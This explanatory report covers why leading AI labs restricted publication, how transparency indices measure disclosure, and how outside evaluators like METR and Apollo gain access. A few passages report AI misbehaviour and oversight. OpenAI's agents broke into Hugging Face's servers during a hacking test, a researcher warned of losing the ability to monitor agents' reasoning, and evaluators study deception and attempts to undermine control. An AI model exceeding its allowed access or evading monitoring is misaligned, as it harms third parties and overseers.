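Terence Tao (2026) warned of the same incentive in mathematics in posts on September 8, the day OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution. AI can now solve many problems quickly once someone has identified them, so promising problems have become the scarce resource. Even a rumour that someone is working on one, Tao wrote, can set off a massive AI effort that solves it before the original project can reach its potential. Mathematicians may therefore stop telling each other which directions look promising, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

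Such an effort needs little skill. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a professor at Ohio State University, describes trying it on a public list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics about counting and arranging things. Anderson asked Claude which problems were most suitable, then gave three of them to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using prompts that contained no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going. The models produced solutions to two of the problems in a couple of hours and reported progress on the third. Mathematicians write such lists to attract people to their field and give graduate students something to work on, but anyone with a subscription can now give the problems to a model.

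Tao also described the case of Stadlmann, a young mathematician who published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* recounts that several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published first. In another case, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, was working with a mathematician at Anthropic on a major open problem. He alleged that a parallel effort at OpenAI built on their work before they released it, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

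The publishing model fits these cases if it treats finished and unfinished work separately. A finished proof brings its author credit but usually no money, so the author should publish it at once, especially if an AI company might find it next week. An unfinished idea earns little credit, and an author who reveals it can lose the whole result to someone else. A mathematician may therefore publish proofs sooner while becoming more reluctant to discuss ideas. The two-lab table also applies, because everyone gains from hearing other people's ideas but risks losing by sharing their own.

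András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. For Juhász, the goal is more public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. This is a good answer to people who want to reserve problems for humans, but it doesn't answer Tao's worry about sharing. Unless AI becomes as good at finding promising directions as it is at following them, people who keep their ideas to themselves also hold back public knowledge.

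Tao partly blames AI companies, which refuse to disclose their negative results or how they reached their solutions. Without a record of the problems the models failed to solve, mathematicians cannot tell which problems they could still discuss openly without losing them to AI. The companies have little reason to publish such a record, because it would earn them hardly any credit and would show competitors what their models cannot do.

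## How the leading AI labs restricted publication

### OpenAI

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to share papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but Google and Facebook were hiring from the same small group of researchers, so the promise also helped OpenAI recruit.

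Ilya Sutskever, its research director, already expected the openness to end. In 2016, three weeks after the announcement, he emailed Elon Musk and other founders about an article on the dangers of publishing AI research. The article argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the result. In the rest of that sentence, which UPI (2024) quotes, he gave a competitive reason for openness, calling sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in answer to a lawsuit by Musk.

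OpenAI made part of this public in its 2018 charter. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards. The charter doesn't mention competition as a reason. But OpenAI's leaders also wrote in it that they had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how it turned out. That was going to be expensive. In early 2017 they had worked out that they would need billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

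OpenAI first acted on the charter's forecast in February 2019, with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people could misuse the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that only a few would do so at first, which would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Some critics pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make.

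OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the next nine months, and in November it released the full model's weights. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that misuse was possible. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so OpenAI thought the last step would add little risk. Withholding the weights was also becoming less effective. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, and others had released bigger ones.

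OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced GPT-2, but it was about to look for investors and set up its capped-profit company within weeks. By June 2020 it was selling API access to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights instead: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could run such large models, and the company could cut off customers who misused an API but could not take back weights. The models' size was a good reason to offer an API but a poor one to withhold the weights, since customers could still have used the API if the weights were public. OpenAI did act on its concern about misuse, reviewing each customer's application before it could go live. In September it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its largest investor, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

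When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, the number of weights, the hardware, the compute, the dataset or the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did publish test scores, a long account of the model's risks, and software for running evaluations. It also showed that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on one measure from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the graph of this prediction shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much GPT-4 used.

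ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier, and Google was hurrying to respond. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more salient of the two reasons for the time being, but that he expected safety to become more important later. He also thought the company's early openness had been wrong. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) quotes his prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

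### Google DeepMind

Until the end of 2022 Google published its research openly but was cautious about releasing products. Its researchers published the Transformer, and some of them built a chatbot years before ChatGPT. But executives worried that public demonstrations might harm the company's reputation and search advertising, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

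ChatGPT reversed both policies. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI research, told staff that they could publish papers only after Google had turned the work into products, because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Washington Post reported the change in May 2023, in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two people who knew about the meeting. Researchers working on language models had faced stricter reviews since December 2022. Many of the employees watching the announcement responded with cheerful emoji, hoping Google would regain its lead. Others worried that rivals would now publish their discoveries first, and some left.

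Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had laid off that January, compared the change to a move from peacetime to wartime. In peacetime a company gains from publishing because the whole field grows, but in wartime it also has to care how fast its competitors' share is growing.

In April 2023 Google merged Dean's division, Google Brain, with DeepMind, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. Two years later the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists at the merged laboratory. According to Slashdot's summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. It also held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, the kind of delay that suits a firm with a short but valuable lead under the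 publishing model in the previous section. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now.

The vetting covered findings as well as methods. Three former researchers told the Financial Times that the company was especially reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers also blocked some papers on weaknesses in competitors' models because they did not want to seem hostile. The restrictions were a direct reason for some researchers to leave. One called being unable to publish a "career killer", which fits the evidence that many scientists will accept lower pay to be able to publish.

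Google DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. Both this and the scientists' account can be true, because a laboratory with thousands of employees can publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and the theory of learning while holding back the few dozen that would help someone build a better model than Gemini.

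Hassabis gave much the same explanation in a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026). He said that intense commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some things as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. He also thought that the pullback in open research was slowing AI down, and that this might be good because society needed time to prepare.

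### Meta

For a decade Meta was the most open of the large American companies. On February 24, 2023, it announced Llama, a language model, and shared the code and training details. Researchers and officials could apply for the weights, but within about a week someone had leaked them. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it let anyone download the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and it did the same with later versions. Björkegren notes that by 2024 people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times.

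Meta was behind OpenAI and Google at the time and had little to lose from openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 essay that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Its revenue came from advertising, and cheap AI from any source could make its apps more attractive. Free models also prevented OpenAI or Google from controlling a technology that Meta would have to buy.

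In 2025 Meta began to change course. Its Llama 4 models were poorly received that spring, and critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then spent $14.3 billion on 49 percent of Scale AI, a data company, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and went on an expensive hiring spree. In July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible. But he expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

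As part of its reorganisation, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October, but none in the group to which many of the expensive new recruits belonged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts included jobs at FAIR, LeCun's academic-style laboratory. FAIR had been competing with product teams for computing power, according to R&D World. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

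Meta's new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release the weights. At first Meta used the model mainly in its own apps and offered API access only to selected partners in a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark more closed than its rivals' models, which any paying customer could use. Meta hoped to open later versions.

Zuckerberg's safety explanation is hard to test because Meta's commercial position changed at the same time. Muse Spark was more capable than Llama 4, so it may have been more dangerous to release. But in Meta's own tests it was roughly level with models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sold. Meta had also just spent billions on the people who built it, and publishing the weights would have given competitors much of what that money had bought.

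### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has never promised to publish everything. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of March 2023, the company sorted its research into three areas: making AI more capable, training it to behave safely, and checking whether it is safe. It said it would generally not publish work on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Anthropic has published much of its safety research, such as studies of what goes on inside a model.

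The same statement contains some evidence that Anthropic meant this. The company had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out, and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, although nobody could have known then how popular one would be. Since 2023, however, Anthropic has sold access to Claude, which also gives it a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. Outsiders can no longer tell from the policy alone which reason explains it.

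In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it said the model was far better at hacking than earlier ones. Only selected organisations received it, to secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the public evidence supported part of Anthropic's claim. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. On June 9 Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

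### DeepSeek and OpenAI's later releases

Some companies have moved towards openness. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that performed about as well. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and published a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce the reasoning. The paper also described two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model R1 was built on, gives the architecture, the number of weights (671 billion), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million chip-hours). OpenAI had withheld all four for GPT-4.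 DeepSeek did not release the training data.

DeepSeek was little known outside China, and because a hedge fund owned it, it did not depend on selling access to its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast. He also thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that it helped the company attract good people. In 2016, Sutskever had made the same point about recruitment.

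Days after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI (2024) had recommended this kind of test for open-weight models to the US government. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a better model, but did not release its weights.

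OpenAI has also published its models' output. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. On that estimate, it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on such proofs. Mathematicians can use these results without knowing anything about the model, but OpenAI's competitors learn only that it exists and how good it is.

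In November OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of its base models over several years. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. The evaluator METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This helps governments and anyone else trying to work out how much time they have to prepare. Competitors can also learn from it that a large improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it. Because the test code is private, no one outside OpenAI can run the same test on another company's model.

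### Commerce or safety?

Companies seldom publish the discussions in which they decide to withhold something. But commercial and safety motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| | If the motive is commercial | If the motive is safety |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab withholds | Methods that rivals could copy, and findings that make its product look bad | Weights and methods that would help someone do harm |
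| When it starts | When the work begins to earn money or a rival catches up | When a model becomes dangerous, even if it earns nothing |
| Whom it excludes | Competitors; paying customers get access | Likely misusers; trusted researchers and defenders get access first |

The timing of the restrictions does little to show whether the labs wanted to protect profits or prevent misuse. Björkegren notes that some observers found it telling that the labs became secretive just as their models became economically useful. But a model that writes better code is worth more to both customers and criminals, so either motive would lead labs to become more secretive as models improve. The best evidence comes from cases in which the two motives would lead a lab to act differently.

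Google's change in 2023 fits the commercial account best. Dean blamed a competitor and made publication depend on whether Google had a product to sell. In the same period, Google relaxed its requirements for releasing experimental AI tools to small groups. A company that had become more worried about harm is unlikely to have released more tools while publishing less. The papers on Gemini's weaknesses are further evidence, since people concerned with safety should want others to know about those weaknesses. Google DeepMind also delayed its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro until after the model was available, and British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust, as Nolan (2025) reported.

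GPT-2 fits the safety account better. OpenAI had no product to protect. It named a specific danger, gave trusted partners early access to the larger versions, watched for misuse, and released the weights when it found little. The warning also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity shortly before it went looking for investors. OpenAI may well have welcomed that, but a company interested only in publicity had no need to spend nine months studying the risks. Finding little misuse by November also doesn't prove that the original worry was unreasonable, since OpenAI couldn't have known in February what it would find.

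Not launching Claude in 2022 and restricting Mythos Preview probably both cost Anthropic money. Mythos Preview went to organisations that could use it for defence, and wider sales followed once there were safeguards, largely as one would expect if the motive was safety. The restriction also advertised how capable the model was, and a company short of computing power might have limited its customers anyway. But commercial motives alone would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations based on whether they had software to defend.

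The safety case for withholding weights is also much stronger than the case for withholding methods. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its models and cut them off. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had been running downloaded copies on their own machines. But this doesn't justify hiding GPT-4's size or the hardware it was trained on. Knowing the number of weights doesn't help a spammer, who would still need tens of millions of dollars to train such a model, but it does help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run.

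Sutskever's email also gave a safety reason for withholding methods, which is that a detailed paper could help people with plenty of hardware and little caution build something dangerous sooner. Anthropic's policy of not publishing capability research rests on a similar worry about speed. If this argument is right, the paper should be kept mainly from other AI companies and governments. A lab protecting its profits would exclude many of the same readers, so it is very hard to infer a lab's motive from whom it excludes.

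People inside the labs may not separate commercial motives from safety motives. OpenAI argues in its charter that influence over AI depends on staying at the front of the field. Staying there takes money, which comes from selling something competitors don't have. For someone who accepts that reasoning, guarding a trade secret is part of the safety plan. This belief may be sincere, but it can justify keeping almost anything secret, and it gives a company no reason to stop when secrecy and safety conflict, as they do when a safety report is late.

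Safety and commercial motives have both played a part, though not equally at every lab. Safety probably explains much of what Anthropic has held back, and why OpenAI, before it had anything to sell, already expected to become secretive. Commercial motives better explain when labs stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI warned in 2018 that it would publish less, but it still described GPT-3 in detail in 2020. It stopped describing its main models in 2023, when they had become a successful product and Google was trying to catch up. DeepSeek and, in earlier years, Meta also fit the commercial explanation. They were behind, did not depend on selling access to their models, and gave the models away.

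### Models that stay inside the company

A lab can also keep a finished model for its own use. Some time nearly always passes between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and improvements before it launched GPT-4. The model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts was still unreleased when OpenAI posted them.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere what the companies would do with models that can do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). By one count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the advanced models for internal use. By another, limited to the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected them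 to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. The sample is small, and most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, so the exact shares don't mean much.

Among their reasons, preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews and limited computing power in 10. Chips used to answer customers' questions are unavailable for research, and one former employee of a frontier lab guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Only six interviews mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, and some of those concerns were commercial. One interviewee counted in this group expected companies to hold back their largest models because running them for the public was uneconomical and because rivals could train cheaper models on the large models' answers.

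Ten interviewees thought that the need for money would instead push companies to sell their best models. A start-up founder argued that labs have to raise billions of dollars a year, and must show investors growing revenue to do so, which makes it expensive to keep a model off the market. A company could get around this by selling a smaller model trained to imitate its best one, and keeping the best one for its own use. It would still have revenue to show investors, but outsiders would have no way to test the model doing the company's research.

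## How much AI companies still disclose

Researchers have counted the papers that companies publish and checked what companies disclose against a list of questions, but outsiders can't count the papers that a company decides not to publish.

### A score out of 100

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other American universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Developers get one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, gives 34 points to what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how the company distributes it and how people use it.

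The 13 companies in the 2025 edition scored 41 on average, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition so far, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

Much of the drop comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored badly and account for about half of the drop. Without them the average is 49. Only nine companies appear in both years, of which seven lost points and two, IBM and Writer, gained, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The reported changes imply that the nine lost at most about 10 points on average, and that the median company lost five or six. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives the two biggest falls, Meta's from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral's from 55 to 18. Together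 they make up about two-thirds of the points the seven lost.

The researchers also merged some questions, made others harder and added new ones, for example on what the model cost to build. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing less, but some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had published the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

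Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report on themselves, but only 30 percent did in 2025. The researchers gathered the information themselves that year for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies' own reports often contain information they have not published elsewhere. When the index first asked for these reports, in 2024, companies revealed something new on about 17 of the 100 questions on average, which explains much of that year's rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Some of the 2025 drop may be due to companies declining to report again. Most previously scored companies probably became only a little less open, while Meta, Mistral and OpenAI changed much more, with OpenAI losing 14 points.

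Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score. The five developers of open-weight models averaged 50 and the eight others about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The type of customer seems to matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all of them sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

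The index also covers much more than open science. Companies earn points for publishing terms of use, whistleblower protections and a list of large government contracts, none of which would help anyone reproduce a model. This is partly why DeepSeek scored only 32, less than Anthropic, even though DeepSeek explained in unusual detail how it built V3 and R1 while Anthropic keeps its training methods secret.

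Some individual questions better show whether other researchers can check and build on a company's work. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only IBM described its training data well enough for someone else to recreate it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how many of the answers a model had already seen.

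### Models without their training code

According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Part of the change may be because universities now build hardly any notable models.

Many developers gave away their finished models in 2025 but kept the training code private. The most common way to release a notable model that year was through an API, which 45 models used, but the next most common was to let anyone download the weights and use them without restrictions.

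Missing information also distorts statistics about the whole field. The largest models have probably grown over the past three years, but the largest reported size has stayed at about a trillion weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the size of several of their biggest models. Epoch AI can still estimate a model's training compute from the chips and time used. If it doesn't know those, it makes a much rougher estimate by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

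### What companies publish in journals and at conferences

Companies working without universities produced 17 of Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. The drop coincided with stricter publication policies. In early 2023 Google began holding back papers, and a year later Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that the top AI firms were asking staff to keep their achievements secret.

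The fall from 19 to six has possible explanations besides withholding. The count leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities, and Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The database may also be missing reports that companies publish only on their own websites. Competition has increased too: between 2023 and 2024, China's papers in the top 100 rose from 34 to 41 and Australia's from two to 14. The list will change because papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations, but that is also true of universities' papers and doesn't obviously put companies at a disadvantage. The fall is still large enough that withholding probably explains some of it, though the accounts of people who worked in the labs are better evidence.

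In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured industry's role by funding rather than authorship. They searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for mentions of company funding. The share of papers with such funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures understate industry's role because authors sometimes forget to mention funding, and a company's own researchers may see no reason to thank their employer. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the largest AI conference.

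Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving from conferences to their own channels, citing the Llama and GPT-4 reports as examples. Both reports came out in 2023, after the study's data end. The small drop between 2020 and 2022 also came too early to be a reaction to ChatGPT.

Citation figures give an idea of what the field loses when a company stops publishing. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Money is probably not the only reason for the gap, since companies can also recruit well-known researchers and they release tools, such as Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch, that thousands of others then cite.

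Another of their comparisons is misleading. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 percent of those with public or non-profit funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing one by the other makes a large group look worse, and the group with public or non-profit funding was five times as large.

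Start-ups publish very little. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for work on unreliable medical research, and two colleagues studied 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. They posted the results on the preprint site bioRxiv in July 2026. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies had never led a research paper. The headline slightly overstates this finding, because the 166 would include any company that had only helped with a university's paper. Sixteen companies accounted for 60 percent of the papers and 92 percent of the citations. OpenAI had the most citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers.

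Ioannidis had earlier criticised Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that was valued at $9 billion without publishing evidence that its technology worked. The company turned out to be a fraud. The new study found almost no correlation (0.017) between an AI company's value and the number of papers it had published, so investors seem to rely on other information.

The study covers start-ups, so it leaves out established companies such as Google and Meta, which have published far more. A count of papers also misses blog posts, technical reports on company websites, and models and code released without a paper. Many of the 317 companies presumably build products on other people's models and have little research to report. A start-up that has never published hasn't become more secretive, so the study can't show whether the field is closing.

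### System cards and disclosure laws

When a leading lab releases a model, it now usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests of the model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Some cards are long, but they are meant to show that a model is safe enough to release, and they seldom explain how the company made it. Wan and colleagues found that companies often report test results in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The cards also vary from company to company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, complained that OpenAI's card for that model left out many things that Anthropic includes in its own.

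California and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks, although they may redact trade secrets. For models that stay inside the company, developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to a state agency rather than publishing them.

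The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and it lets the European Commission enforce those rules from August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also keep technical documentation, including the training method and the compute used, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. A regulator can therefore learn much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, but competitors and academics still can't.

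It is hard to tell how much the laws have changed what companies disclose. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law, scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that didn't. Most of the difference was in information about how people may use the models. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

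### METR at Anthropic

A company can also let a few outsiders see what it won't publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

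Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

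METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on November 5. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

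METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion and its word that there are good reasons for it, but can't check those reasons. This is still more than Anthropic alone had offered. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though so far by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but the public would not have known how close the estimate was to two without an outsider who had read both versions.

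Evaluators' reports cannot replace published research for other scientists. METR can tell them that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but not how to reproduce the improvement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has also worked with METR, at first on stricter terms. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated, and its main technical contact at OpenAI was the safety researcher Tomek Korbak.

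In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave, verbally and without details, was "the way I communicated with METR", and added that "talking to METR was my job." Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and believed these warnings were the real reason. Balesni reported being faulted for talking too much to outside safety organisations, understood this to mean leaking the company's intellectual property, and denied doing so. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes these posts at length. In an open letter, the three wrote that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company,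 as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

OpenAI's account is different. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They wrote that the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe that breach. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

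Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, because the company has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received any. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief reflects OpenAI's reputation more than knowledge of the facts. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were critics. Whatever the reason, other employees now know that people who worked closely with an outside evaluator lost their jobs, but they don't know exactly what to avoid.

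### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but on November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

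Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed public terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

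| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model and some internal information | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly |
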